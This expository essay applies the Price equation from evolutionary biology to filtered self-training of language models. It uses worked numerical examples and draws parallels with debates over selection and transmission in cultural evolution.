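# Rejection sampling and output filtering in a Price decomposition of model value change

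## The Price equation and training on filtered outputs

The Price equation is a formula from evolutionary biology for the change in a population's average trait from one generation to the next. It splits the change into a part that arises because some parents leave more offspring than others and a part that arises because offspring differ from their parents. George Price published the equation in *Selection and Covariance* (1970), a note on genetics that he presented as one application of a general mathematical treatment of selection.

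Developers of AI models often train one language model on text that another model wrote, after discarding part of that text. The Price equation looks well suited to describing the change that results. If the new model is more cautious or more flattering than the old one, we can ask how much of the difference came from the filtering. That contribution could belong in either of the equation's two terms, and it is not obvious which is right.

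### Derivation

Each parent in a population has a number z for the trait of interest, such as height. A parent's fitness, w, is the number of offspring it leaves. Offspring need not match their parent, so their average trait is z + Δz, where Δz is the average change from parent to offspring. A bar or the letter E denotes an average over all the parents, so z̄ is the mean trait and w̄ is the mean fitness.

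Each parent contributes w offspring with an average trait of z + Δz. The mean trait of the whole offspring generation, z̄′, is therefore

z̄′ = E[w(z + Δz)] / w̄

Multiplying both sides by w̄ and expanding the bracket gives

w̄z̄′ = E(wz) + E(wΔz)

Now subtract w̄z̄ from both sides. The left side becomes w̄Δz̄, where Δz̄ = z̄′ − z̄ is the change in the mean. On the right, E(wz) − w̄z̄ is the definition of the covariance of w and z, which is positive when parents with high z tend to have high fitness and negative when they tend to have low fitness. The result is the Price equation:

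w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Dividing by mean fitness, w̄, gives the change in mean z. Cov(w, z)/w̄ is the selection term, and E(wΔz)/w̄ is the transmission term, the average parent-to-offspring change weighted by each parent's number of offspring. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives the same form from the frequencies of types. Some authors, including Gardner (2020) in *Price's equation made clear*, scale fitness to have a mean of 1, which removes w̄ from the equation.

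Three invented plants show the arithmetic.

| Plant | Height z (cm) | Offspring w | Δz (cm) | Height of each offspring (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 0 | none | none |
| B | 60 | 2 | −10 | 50 |
| C | 90 | 4 | −10 | 80 |

The parents' mean height is 60 cm and their mean fitness is 2. Two offspring are 50 cm tall and four are 80 cm, so the mean rises by 10 cm to 70 cm. For the selection term, E(wz) is (0 + 120 + 360)/3 = 160. Subtracting w̄z̄ = 120 leaves a covariance of 40, and dividing by 2 gives +20 cm. For the transmission term, E(wΔz) is (0 − 20 − 40)/3 = −20, and dividing by 2 gives −10 cm. Plant A has no offspring and so no measurable Δz, but its fitness of zero removes it from the sum. The two terms add up to the observed +10 cm. The change in the mean alone doesn't show that tall plants had many more offspring, or that the offspring were shorter than their parents.

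The Price equation does not require biological reproduction. *The Price Equation Since Price* (Mann, 2025) works through one of Price's own examples, a shopper choosing apples, in which each apple is its own "offspring". Three apples have quality scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, with a mean of 0.5. The shopper takes only the best one, so the mean in the basket is 0.9, and the whole increase of 0.4 is due to selection. If the shopper first handles every apple roughly and lowers its quality by 0.05, selection still contributes +0.4, transmission contributes −0.05, and the mean in the basket is 0.85.

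### The equation as an identity

The derivation used only definitions and algebra, so Gardner classes the equation as a mathematical identity. Because it is an identity, it holds for any two populations whose members have trait values and parent-offspring links, but it cannot be used by itself to forecast anything. Nettle (2020) points out in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* that one can fill in the numbers only once the descendants have their traits, and that the next generation may have a different covariance and a different average Δz. Calculating the 70 cm above, for example, required knowing how many offspring each plant had and how tall they grew. Any predictive content comes from extra assumptions about fitness and inheritance.

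*The problem with the price equation* (2020) argues that, because the equation is so general, its terms have a sensible interpretation in some simple linear models but not in other models. Gardner defends the equation on the grounds that it supplies a general definition of selection, which a model built on particular assumptions cannot do, and that it was never meant to model a particular population.

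The transmission term has a looser definition than its name suggests. Frank stresses that it holds everything that the chosen expression for selection leaves out, lightning strikes included. Where a process lands therefore depends partly on what the analyst has decided to count as fitness. And since the two sides balance under any consistent choice, the fact that they balance is no evidence that the choice was a good one. (Whether the covariance also measures a cause is a further matter.)

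The same generality allows the equation to describe learning algorithms. In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025), Frank rewrites many of them in terms of the equation, including the gradient descent used to train neural networks.

### The training loop

In training on filtered outputs, a language model, the teacher, answers a set of prompts, often several times each. A filter keeps some of the answers and discards the rest. The developer then trains another model, the student, to reproduce the kept answers by raising the probability it gives to each successive token in them. This is called supervised fine-tuning. If the developer repeats the process, the student becomes the next teacher.

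Rejection sampling is the part of this loop that generates outputs and discards some of them. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (2026) describes a simple version for reasoning problems, which samples several worked answers to each prompt, keeps those that end in a correct result, and trains on them. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as standard for language-model agents, which carry out tasks over many steps.

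*Marathoner* (2026), a project on agents that work for very long stretches, used filtering on a large scale. The teacher model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese lab Moonshot, attempted about 53,000 tasks in each of three software environments. The filter kept 40,820 of the resulting trajectories (full records of an agent's work on a task), or about 26% if Kimi K3 made one attempt per task in each environment. The project then trained Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, on the trajectories that passed.

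The teacher and student need not be separate models. In *Never Stop Thinking* (2026), a paper on agents that reason continuously while they talk, the developers kept training the same model on its own surviving outputs, 221 of 1,320 in the first round. In *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning produced four candidate answers per question, and the developers used the roughly one million survivors to retrain from an earlier, clean checkpoint. STaR, an early form of the loop, also returns to a base model each time.

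The loop is also used outside mathematics and code. When Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it explained that Claude writes responses in line with the document's values and ranks possible responses, and that both can be used to train future versions. Ranking becomes filtering when a developer keeps only the top-ranked responses.

### Kinds of filter

From here on, a filter is any rule or reviewer that keeps some outputs and discards others without changing them. The keep probability a(y), the chance that the filter keeps output y, fully describes its behaviour. The acceptance rate is the average of a(y) over all the teacher's outputs.

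A correctness checker compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the code against tests. *Marathoner* required a trajectory to pass every unit test, so each trajectory's keep probability was either 1 or 0. When answers are free text, another language model can compare them with the known solution. *VSearcher* (2026), a paper on web-search agents, used Gemini-3-Pro as the teacher and a Qwen model as the judge, and 1,301 trajectories passed. A correctness check may cover only part of the text the student trains on. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) describes a case in which the checker extracted and ran a block of code while the student trained on the whole response, so unrelated text that followed a correct program also passed.

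A reward model is a neural network that scores how good an answer is, usually after training on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. The Chinese company DeepSeek built one for helpfulness from 66,000 such pairs, using another of its models to judge which answer in each pair was better, and used the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). A developer can turn a reward model into a filter by keeping answers that score above a cut-off or by keeping only the highest-scoring answer in each group. With the second method, whether an answer is kept depends on the teacher's other answers to the same prompt.

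A classifier filter sorts answers into categories and drops the unwanted ones. DeepSeek's safety scorer, which was trained on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labeled "safe" or "unsafe", could act as one if a threshold were added. People can also filter answers. They are slow, but they can catch faults that no rule anticipated. Because reviewers disagree, one may keep an answer that another would drop, and that answer's keep probability is then between 0 and 1.

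These filters select outputs but do not write them. *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026), a study of models that repair structured workflows, states that its automatic verifier mattered as an admission rule and did not generate answers. The verifier accepted answers for 16 of 32 cases, and training on those 16 raised the model's success on fresh cases from 10 of 48 to 21 of 48. However, the verifier also returned feedback on failed attempts, and six of the 16 cases succeeded only on a later try, so it had some influence on what the model wrote next and was not purely a filter.

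Slinko and colleagues test another borderline design. A critic model marks the faulty steps in a failed run, and the student model reads those steps as context without learning to reproduce them. This improved the rate of solved software tasks by 3.7%, compared with 2.4% for discarding failed runs entirely. The method filters parts of an answer, which suggests that a whole output is not the only possible unit.

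### Scoring a value as a trait

The Price equation needs a number z, but a model's values are not numbers. The usual solution is to fix a set of test prompts, collect the model's answers, and mark each answer 1 if it shows the value and 0 if it does not. The average is the share of answers that show the value. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) formalize this by giving each prompt-answer pair a trait score and defining a model's trait level as the average score over prompts held out from training. One of their traits is sycophancy, here the tendency to follow a user's wrong hint. They asked a model 512 arithmetic questions, each with two different wrong hints, and measured how much more often it chose a given wrong answer when the hint suggested it.

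In the running example, 40% of a hypothetical teacher's answers to the test prompts are cautious, meaning that they warn the user of a risk. A cautious answer has a trait score of 1, any other answer scores 0, and the teacher as a whole scores 0.40, so answers and models are scored on the same scale.

The test prompts and the rule for marking answers have to stay the same from teacher to student, since otherwise a change in either could be mistaken for a change in the model. *Never Stop Thinking*, for example, describes a model that had a habit of speaking its private reasoning aloud. The training filter's detector discarded 34% of the model's fresh trajectories for this, while a broader detector flagged 61%. After filtered training, the broader detector flagged 26%. Comparing the filter's 34% with that 26% would have greatly understated the drop. These shares measure only behaviour, so two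 models can both score 0.40 on caution for different internal reasons.

### Where the filter goes

Suppose a developer filters the answers of the 40%-cautious teacher, trains a student on the remaining answers, and finds that the student's score differs from 0.40. Which term of the Price equation should include the filter's contribution?

Like Mann's shopper, the filter chooses among the teacher's answers without changing them. The answers differ in fitness because only some of them affect the next model, so on this view the filter looks like selection.

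But the filter also determines which of the teacher model's outputs the student learns from, and the student may differ from the teacher because of what the filter omits. If models are the things that inherit, filtering looks like transmission because it distorts what passes from parent to offspring.

Published uses of the equation differ on what the population is. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) applies it to a population of AI genotypes, and Soubki and colleagues apply it to pairs of prompts and answers. Gardner says any claim about selection has to specify four things: the unit that selection acts on, the set of units that compete, the character under study, and the quantity that counts as fitness. The training loop determines the character, which here is caution, but leaves open whether the unit is a single answer or a whole model. Fitness means something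 different in each case.

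## Biased copying and biased transmission in the study of culture

Researchers who study culture have debated a similar question for decades. Songs, recipes and boat designs spread because people learn them from one another, and learners can shift the average in two ways. As Richerson and Boyd (2000) note in *Evolution*, people choose among variants and often modify what they imitate. The Price equation and the usual vocabulary both separate choosing from modifying, but in much of the literature "biased transmission" means the choosing, whereas Price's transmission term contains the modifying. People who agree on the facts of a case can therefore still disagree about whether transmission was biased.

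### Two meanings of biased transmission

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, whose models underlie much of the field, treat guided variation and biased transmission in separate chapters of *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). In biased transmission, learners are more likely to adopt some variants than others. They may favour a variant because it is useful or easy to remember (content bias), because most people around them have it (conformist bias), or because someone successful has it (prestige bias). Guided variation is the change learners make to a variant after acquiring it, for example by trial and error. Researchers influenced by the anthropologist Dan Sperber use the broader term biased transformation. In their view, people usually rebuild what they saw or heard from their own knowledge and tastes rather than copying it bit by bit, and so tend to change it in similar directions.

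Lewens, in *Cultural Selection* (2024), uses deer to explain why learners' choice between variants is not simply called selection. If fast deer escape predators and leave more young, the herd gets faster by natural selection. If fast and slow deer leave equal numbers of young, but a quirk of inheritance gives both kinds fast young, the herd still gets faster. Biologists don't usually call this second case selection, because the fast deer were no fitter. Boyd and Richerson applied the same distinction to culture. For them, cultural selection occurs when a trait helps a person attract more learners, and biased transmission occurs when learners pay equal attention to everyone but take up one variant more readily.

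Whether a Price equation leads to the same conclusion depends on how fitness is defined. Lewens imagines two ways of building a kayak, A and B, whose users attract equal attention, although B is easier to learn. For example, suppose that half the builders in a village use A (score 0) and half use B (score 1). There are as many newcomers as builders, and each newcomer watches one builder of each kind and then adopts B. The average score rises from 0.5 among the builders to 1 among the newcomers.

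If a builder's fitness is the number of newcomers who watched, all builders are equally fit and the covariance is zero. The whole +0.5 goes into the transmission term, since half of the links run from an A builder to a newcomer who uses B. If fitness is instead the number of newcomers who took their method from that builder, only B builders have nonzero fitness. Those newcomers also use B, so the whole +0.5 goes into the selection term. Cultural versions of the Price equation generally define fitness the second way, so what Boyd and Richerson call biased transmission appears in the selection term.

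| What happens | Term in Boyd and Richerson's work | Term of the cultural Price equation |
|---|---|---|
| A trait helps a person attract more learners | Cultural selection | Selection |
| Learners prefer to copy some variants | Biased transmission | Selection |
| Learners change what they copy | Guided variation | Transmission |

Specialists use these terms differently. Lewens notes that Alex Mesoudi, another theorist of cultural evolution, classifies content bias as cultural selection. Baravalle and Luque, in *Towards a Pricean foundation for cultural evolutionary theory* (2022), regard the choice as "largely conventional" but propose a rule: a process that changes a variant's content belongs to transmission, and one that changes only how common the variant is belongs to selection.

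### Cultural fitness

The version of the equation that counts influence comes from El Mouden, André and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural transmission and the evolution of human behaviour*. They define person A as a cultural ancestor of person B if A's value of the trait influenced B's. Each link from an ancestor i to a learner j has a weight γᵢⱼ, which says how strong the influence was. The cultural fitness of i is the sum of these weights over everyone whom i influenced:

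cᵢ = Σⱼ γᵢⱼ

If a learner takes three quarters of a singing style from an aunt and a quarter from a neighbour, the aunt's fitness rises by 0.75 and the neighbour's by 0.25. Fitness in this sense need not be connected to having children, and it doesn't require a fixed number of ancestors, as human genetics does.

In a population of constant size N, the weights add up to N. Mean cultural fitness is then 1, and the Price equation needs no division:

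Δz̄ = Cov(c, z) + E(cΔz)

The covariance now relates the trait to influence. The second term compares learners with the people who influenced them, so it includes both guided variation and lapses of memory.

An invented case illustrates the two terms on a smaller scale. A learner hears ten songs, which have 8, 10, 12 and so on up to 26 ornaments (trills and other decorations), or 17 on average. The songs are the population, and a song has a fitness of 1 if the learner goes on to sing it and 0 otherwise. A choosy learner sings only three favourites, which happen to be the plainest, and sings them exactly as heard. A simplifying learner sings all ten but leaves seven ornaments out of each. An ambitious learner picks the three most ornate songs but can't manage them, and drops 14 ornaments from each.

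| Learner | Ornaments in the songs as sung | Mean | Selection term | Transmission term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosy | 8, 10, 12 | 10 | −7 | 0 |
| Simplifying | 1, 3, 5, … 19 | 10 | 0 | −7 |
| Ambitious | 8, 10, 12 | 10 | +7 | −14 |

For the choosy learner, mean fitness is 0.3 and E(wz) is (8 + 10 + 12)/10 = 3. The covariance is 3 − 0.3 × 17 = −2.1, and dividing by 0.3 gives −7. The simplifying learner gives every song the same fitness, so the covariance is zero and the whole fall comes from the changes. The choosy and ambitious learners end up with the same three ornament counts, so an audience that had not heard the originals could not tell from the counts which of the two had preferred plain songs.

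### Three causes of one falling curve

Nettle shows the same ambiguity in a whole population. The simulation has 20 generations of 1,000 singers, and each new singer learns from five singers in the previous generation. The trait is the entropy of a singer's style, meaning how hard it is to predict the next note. Low-entropy songs are repetitive and easy to learn.

In one scenario, singers with low-entropy songs attract more learners, who on average reproduce the entropy of what they heard. The covariance is consistently negative, the transmission term stays near zero, and mean entropy falls through selection alone. In another, learners choose their five singers at random but forget some of the surprising notes and replace them with more predictable ones. The covariance fluctuates around zero, and a consistently negative transmission term lowers mean entropy. In the third, difficult music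 is prestigious, so high-entropy singers attract more learners. Selection pushes entropy up, but the learners simplify the songs so much that mean entropy still falls.

The three curves of mean entropy look almost identical. They cannot reveal the cause of the change because they show only the total, the left side of the Price equation, and infinitely many combinations of selection and transmission terms can produce the same total. Biologists can often infer selection from a steady trend because DNA copying is faithful and mutation has no regular direction, which keeps the average transmission term close to zero. Researchers cannot assume the term is close to zero for human learners. Nettle thinks Darwin may well have been mistaken in attributing the spread of certain word forms to selection.

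Separating selection from transmission requires either a record of who learned from whom and what each learner heard, or an experiment that holds one term fixed. In a transmission chain, each participant reproduces a story or tune for the next. Everyone has exactly one successor, so selection is impossible, yet Nettle reports that such chains quickly produce regular grammar and familiar musical rhythms. Nettle also discusses a study by Eriksson and Coultas, who measured both processes in stories with disgusting content. They recorded which stories people chose to read and, separately, how people's retellings differed from what they had read. Both the choices and the retellings favoured disgust. Eriksson and Coultas called the two processes phases of cultural selection, but Nettle points out that the retelling is transmission.

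A flat curve can hide as much as a falling one. Baravalle and Luque discuss DarwinTunes, an experiment by MacCallum and colleagues in which members of the public rated short loops of computer-generated music. The program removed the worst-rated loops, then recombined and mutated the rest. Musical appeal rose for 500 to 600 generations and levelled off. Either both terms had fallen to zero or they were cancelling out. Further analysis suggested that the listeners' selection was as strong as before, which points to losses in recombination and mutation. (Nettle cites the experiment as one with no average transmission bias. That is hard to square with this explanation of the plateau.)

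### Doubts about cultural inheritance

All of this assumes that we can count an ancestor's descendants before asking how similar they are to it. A fawn is its mother's offspring no matter how slowly it runs. Lewens doubts that culture works this way. In his example, Outgoing Oswald shows off a mediocre gadget, while Shy Simon has built an excellent one that nobody notices. Oswald's audience decide they can do better, and they all build something just like Simon's gadget because the design is intuitive and the parts are cheap.

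Simon influenced none of them, so they are not his cultural descendants. If they are Oswald's, then his design was extremely fit but was wiped out by a huge transmission bias, which is an odd way to describe a design that nobody wanted. If we deny that they are Oswald's descendants because their gadgets are nothing like his, we are using resemblance to decide fitness, and the selection and transmission terms no longer measure separate things. Lewens finds this problem in El Mouden and colleagues' definition, which makes ancestry depend on influence over the trait itself. By contrast, when Price applied selection to the pictures that inspired Musorgsky's *Pictures at an Exhibition*, a picture's productivity could be the number of bars of music it gave rise to, whether or not the music resembled the picture.

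In another of Lewens's cases, bakers have followers who all end up using their hero's technique. The followers might copy every movement from videos, or they might only admire the hero and work out the technique alone, which could happen if talented bakers tend to admire other talented bakers. Resemblance is perfect either way, so the transmission term is zero and any change in the average cake counts as selection, even where much of that change came from the followers' own skill.

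Nettle, who co-wrote the 2014 paper, worries instead that inheritance needs one-way links, whereas people influence each other back and forth. When two colleagues revise a theory by email, for example, neither is the other's ancestor. One remedy is to treat performances of a song, rather than people, as the population, since a later performance can't affect an earlier one. But a performance may draw a little on a great many earlier ones, as well as on films and street noise, and the idea of a parent isn't useful when there are that many. Nettle (2017), in *Hanging On To The Edges*, had already objected that cultural cases differ greatly in how closely they approximate genetic inheritance. The sounds of a native language, which children pick up early and without debate, approximate it fairly closely, but political opinions don't.

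Ramsey and De Block defend cultural fitness as a coherent concept in *Is cultural fitness hopelessly confused?* Baravalle and Luque accept that defining fitness by influence can mix selection with transmission, a point they credit to the philosopher Jonathan Birch, but they treat this mainly as a difficulty in measuring the two forces. Their answer is reasonable when data are missing but weaker in the Oswald case, where we know every fact and still can't settle whose descendants the gadget builders are.

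Lewens does not want to abandon the cultural Price equation, but says its users must either accept a loose notion of fitness or keep the strict one for cases in which productivity and resemblance can be clearly distinguished. Others would change the framework. Baumard and André proposed in 2025 that cultural dynamics could be studied as a form of ecology. Iritani and West describe this approach as simpler and more unified in *Using inclusive fitness and eco-evolutionary theory to model cultural evolution*.

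### A filter between writer and learner

Suppose that a friend, rather than the choosy learner, hears all ten songs and passes on recordings of the plainest three, which the learner then sings faithfully. The selection term is still −7 and the transmission term is still zero, because fitness depends on which songs are passed on, not on who chose them. A filter on a teacher's answers plays the same role as the friend, so it is selection by Baravalle and Luque's rule, as the listeners' ratings were in DarwinTunes. The filter could also be called a transmission bias in Boyd and Richerson's sense, but that doesn't mean it belongs in Price's transmission term.

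A better reason appears when we count singers instead of songs. Suppose one singer performed all ten songs. The singer averages 17 ornaments and the learner 10. With only one singer in the parent population, fitness cannot vary, so the covariance is zero and the whole −7 falls in the transmission term, although nobody altered any of the songs. If ten singers had contributed one song each, the friend would have favoured three singers over the other seven, and the −7 would fall in the selection term again.

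Filtered training avoids some of the problems that Lewens and Nettle find in culture. A developer can record which answers the filter kept before training the student, so an answer's fitness need not depend on whether the student comes to resemble it. Influence within a round also runs one way, since the student cannot affect answers the teacher has already written. But the problem of too many parents remains, because anything the student writes may draw on thousands of kept answers and on all its earlier training. The developer therefore does not know which kept answers a particular student answer descends from.

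## Filtering as selection among a teacher's outputs

By definition, a filter changes how often a teacher's different answers occur without altering any of them, though real reviewers sometimes do more than filter. If selection is a change in how often the variants in a population occur, the filter's contribution belongs in the selection term. A biologist might object to that definition of selection because answers never reproduce, so a discarded answer has not failed to reproduce.

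### Selection without reproduction

Price replied to this objection in *The Nature of Selection*, an essay written around 1971 and published in 1995, after his death. Jäger's *Can language evolution lead to change for the worse?* quotes examples from it, including the fossil record of early humans, in which jawbones are far more common than they were in living skeletons. Jawbones survive better than most other bones, and this difference in survival is enough for selection.

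*The Nature and Units of Social Selection* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2006) reproduces Price's definitions, which start with an earlier set and a later one. Each member of the earlier set corresponds to one member of the later set, though that later member may be empty. The later member can consist of the same material as the earlier one, derive from it, contain copies of it, or have "some other special close relation" to it. Selection on a property is any process that produces the later set so that the amounts of its members are "non-randomly related" to their values of that property. A member of the earlier set can be represented in the later one by having offspring or by simply remaining in it.

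Price used the term "subset selection" for the case where the selected things are simply kept, like the shopper's apples or the answers that pass a filter. Keeping only part of something also counts. In another of Price's examples, which Mann recounts, a chemist mixes a solution from a row of flasks and pours more from the stronger ones. Pouring half of a flask is comparable to keeping an answer with probability 0.5.

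Hodgson and Knudsen, who study economic evolution, contrast subset selection with what they call generative selection, in which the survivors make imperfect copies of themselves and new variants appear. Subset selection can only remove variation, so it eventually has none left to act on. Likewise, a filter cannot raise the share of cautious answers if the teacher wrote none. Hodgson and Knudsen leave artefacts such as pottery and books out of their analysis, although they accept that Price's definition covers them. A teacher's answers are closer to these artefacts than to reindeer or firms.

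### The covariance formula for a filter

Let p(y) be the probability that the teacher writes output y, and z(y) the trait score of that output. The teacher's average trait score, z̄, is the sum of p(y)z(y) over all outputs, and the acceptance rate, ā, is the sum of p(y)a(y). For y to reach the training set, the teacher has to write it and the filter has to keep it, which happens with probability p(y)a(y). Dividing by ā makes these probabilities add up to 1, so the distribution of kept outputs is

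k(y) = p(y)a(y) / ā

The kept mean is the average of z under this distribution, or E(az)/ā, where E is the average over everything the teacher writes. Subtracting the teacher's own average gives

kept mean − z̄ = [E(az) − āz̄] / ā = Cov(a, z) / ā

The right-hand side is the selection term of the Price equation, with the keep probability as fitness. The left-hand side is what animal breeders call the selection differential, the difference in average trait value between the animals they breed from and the whole herd. There is no transmission term yet, because filtering does not change the trait score of any output it keeps.

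A filter can change the distribution of answers even when the selection differential is zero. Mann discusses stabilising selection, which removes both extremes and leaves the average unchanged. Suppose reviewers score caution as 0, 0.5 or 1, a third of the answers get each score, and the filter keeps only the answers with 0.5. The mean is 0.5 before and after, so the covariance is zero, but the variance falls from 0.167 to 0. The covariance formula gives this change, −0.167, if we apply it to the squared distance from the old mean, (z − z̄)², instead of to z. The kept distribution k(y) contains all such changes, which is a reason to look at it directly.

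### One step of the replicator equation

The replicator equation describes how the shares of competing types change when each type grows in proportion to its fitness. In its discrete form, with perfect copying, a type's new share is its old share multiplied by its fitness and divided by the mean fitness. The formula for k(y) has this form, with a(y) as the fitness, so one pass through a filter is one step of the replicator equation.

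It is also Bayes' rule, where p(y) is the prior probability of an output, a(y) is the probability that the output passes, and k(y) is the probability of the output given that it passed. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) points out this correspondence between selection and Bayesian updating, and cautions that the shared algebra does not imply that a process will converge or optimise anything.

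*Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) describes a special case of filtering with a reward model, in which the filter keeps an output with reward r with probability exp((r − r_max)/α). Here r_max is an upper limit on the reward, and a smaller α makes the filter stricter. The kept outputs follow the same distribution that reinforcement learning targets when it maximises reward with a penalty for moving away from the original model.

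Strict versions require many samples for each one they accept. With α = 1, an output one point below the maximum has a 37% chance of passing, but with α = 0.1 its chance is about 1 in 22,000. Developers often keep a fixed fraction of the samples instead, such as the best of every N. The paper shows that this also leads to the same type of optimum, but for a reshaped reward.

### The one-teacher example

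The hypothetical teacher whose answers are cautious 40% of the time writes 10,000 answers to prompts like those in the test set. The filter keeps half of the cautious answers and a quarter of the others.

| Type of answer | Number before filtering | Keep probability | Number after filtering | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious (z = 1) | 4,000 | 0.50 | 2,000 | 0.400 | 0.571 |
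| Other (z = 0) | 6,000 | 0.25 | 1,500 | 0.600 | 0.429 |
| All | 10,000 | 0.35 | 3,500 | 1 | 1 |

The kept mean is 2,000/3,500 = 0.571, which is 0.171 above the unfiltered mean of 0.40. The covariance formula gives the same difference. E(az) is 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20 and āz̄ is 0.35 × 0.40 = 0.14, so the covariance is 0.06. Dividing by ā = 0.35 gives a selection differential of +0.171.

The two keep probabilities affect the kept mean only through their ratio. The teacher writes cautious and other answers in the ratio 2:3, and the filter is twice as likely to keep a cautious one, so the ratio after filtering is 4:3 and the kept mean is 0.571. A more lenient filter that kept every cautious answer and half of the others would produce the same mean but leave 7,000 answers to train on instead of 3,500.

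The developer trains a student on the 3,500 answers, and 52% of the student's answers to the test prompts are cautious. The training shift is therefore 0.52 − 0.571 = −0.051, and the full account of the change from teacher to student is

+0.12 = +0.171 − 0.051

In output-level accounting, the filter's contribution is larger than the whole observed change because training lost some of the filter's gain. If the student began as a copy of the teacher, it moved about 70% of the way from the teacher's average to the mean of the kept outputs. Other definitions of fitness divide the +0.12 differently. Soubki and colleagues base fitness on the change in a model's own output probabilities, so they would count all of the +0.12 as selection.

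### Keeping versus editing

Hodgson and Knudsen, like Baravalle and Luque, assign changes in content to transmission. A reviewer who edits answers therefore contributes to the transmission term, even if the same reviewer also decides which answers to keep.

Suppose that after filtering, the reviewer adds a warning to 150 of the 1,500 answers that lacked one. The training set now has 2,150 cautious answers out of 3,500, or 0.614. Selection still contributes +0.171, and the edits contribute 150/3,500 = +0.043 through transmission. If the reviewer instead discarded nothing and added warnings to 1,714 of the 6,000 incautious answers, the cautious share would be 0.571, the same as with filtering alone, but the whole increase would be transmission.

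An edit affects the transmission term only if it changes the trait under study. Correcting the spelling of all 3,500 answers has no effect on the term when the trait is caution, but it would have a large effect if the trait were the number of spelling mistakes.

Some published categories of filter include both methods that select outputs and methods that edit them. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, classifies filters by analogy with people's strategies for learning from others. A "critical" filter tests a copy against the world and replaces it if it fails. Le puts two methods in this class because both bring in outside information: training only on reasoning that reached a verified answer, and correcting outputs toward those of an expert. In the Price equation, the first method is selection because it discards the failures, while the second is transmission because it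 rewrites outputs.

Even when a filter edits nothing, whether it leaves each variant unchanged depends on what we count as a variant. Jäger gives an example with four parent objects, one of them grey, and five offspring, two of them grey. The grey share rises from 0.25 to 0.40. If we group the parents by colour, each group's offspring have the same colour as their parents, so the entire +0.15 is selection. If we group them by shape, the square parents are half grey and their offspring two-thirds grey, so selection accounts for only +0.05 and transmission for +0.10. Jäger concludes that the division between selection and transmission is an analytical tool imposed by the modeller.

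If we treated all of the teacher's answers to one prompt as a single variant, discarding some of them would change the make-up of that variant, and part of the filter's effect would appear in the transmission term. The filter's effect falls entirely in the selection term when each output is its own variant, as in output-level accounting.

### Random filters and drift

If a lottery replaces the filter and gives every answer a 35% chance of passing, the keep probability is the same for all answers. Its covariance with caution is therefore exactly zero, and the expected mean caution of the kept answers is 0.40. However, the answers that pass will rarely be exactly 40% cautious. If fitness is defined by the outcome, 1 for a kept answer and 0 for a discarded one, its covariance with caution will almost always be slightly above or below zero. Biologists call this kind of chance change drift.

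The effect of chance depends on how many answers are kept. When 3,500 of 10,000 answers are kept at random, their mean typically differs from 0.40 by about 0.007, so chance could not plausibly produce the +0.171 in the example. When 35 of 100 are kept at random, the typical difference is about 0.067, and a developer who saw a rise of that size would have little reason to think that the filter favoured caution.

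Whether drift counts as selection depends on the definition. Price's phrase "non-randomly related" excludes it. Hodgson and Knudsen require a covariance that differs significantly from zero, which also excludes most drift, yet one of their examples of subset selection is an avalanche that kills reindeer at random. For filters, the keep probability is the better measure of fitness because it separates the filter's systematic effect from chance. Chance still plays a role even when a correctness checker always gives the same verdict on the same answer, because a teacher that samples its answers would produce a different 10,000 on another run.

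*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) separates drift from selection in text that models write and later models learn from. Riis works mostly with n-gram models, which predict the next word from how often it followed the previous few words in a body of text. The first theorem covers the simplest case, in which a model draws M words independently and those words replace all the old text. If a group of words makes up a share μ of the old text, its expected share of the new text is also μ, with variance μ(1 − μ)/M. This is the Wright–Fisher model, the standard account of drift in genetics.

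Rare words disappear first, even though nothing in this process selects against them. A word that occurs once in a text of 100,000 words has about a 37% chance of being absent from the next version, and then it can never return. A group of words that fills k of the text's M places eventually disappears with probability 1 − k/M. Replacing only part of the text each time slows the process without changing that probability. In an experiment on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction with a model that predicted each word from the previous two, 47% of the original vocabulary remained after 12 complete replacements.

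In one experiment, Le compared random and selective filters by training each generation of OPT-125m, a small pretrained language model, on 4,000 short passages generated by the previous one. Each filter started with 8,000 passages. One kept a random half, and the other kept the half to which the model assigned the highest probability. After ten generations, the models retained 0.59 of the original training text's coverage of rare words with no filter, 0.57 with the random filter and 0.05 with the probability filter. Random discarding did no detectable harm because the training set stayed the same size. The probability filter tended to remove passages with rare words, which caused far more loss than drift did.

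A filter's stated criterion does not always predict its covariance with a trait. In a much simpler model based on counts of word sequences, Le found that keeping the most probable sentences affected rare words about as much as keeping a random half. Le suggests that the neural models rank whole lines more sharply. For the count-based model without filters, the Wright–Fisher calculation predicted rare-word coverage to within 0.03 in every generation, although Le had not fitted it to the results.

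Under Riis's second theorem, text that models repeatedly republish without a quality standard settles into a state where looking further back than the models' short context no longer helps to predict it. Certain gradual quality filters can preserve longer patterns indefinitely, if they require patterns that a short-context model could not produce.

### The parentage problem

According to Borgstede (2025), in *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings*, the standard Price equation requires every offspring to have exactly one parent. Filtering a teacher's answers meets this requirement because each kept answer descends only from itself, but a student trained on the kept answers may not meet it, since each of its answers may draw on thousands of them.

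One reply is that the filter's part of the account is complete before this problem arises. The selection differential compares the teacher's outputs with the kept outputs, and both sets exist before training begins. The training shift is then a difference between two averages, which can be calculated without knowing which outputs descend from which.

Borgstede offers a more formal solution, which allows any number of partial parents. Each pair of an earlier item i and a later item j has a weight for how strongly they are related. The fitness of an earlier item, wᵢ, is its average weight over all the later items, scaled so that mean fitness is 1. The weighted traits of the earlier items give a predicted trait for each later item, and Δzⱼ is the difference between the actual trait and the prediction. The equation becomes

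Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(Δzⱼ)

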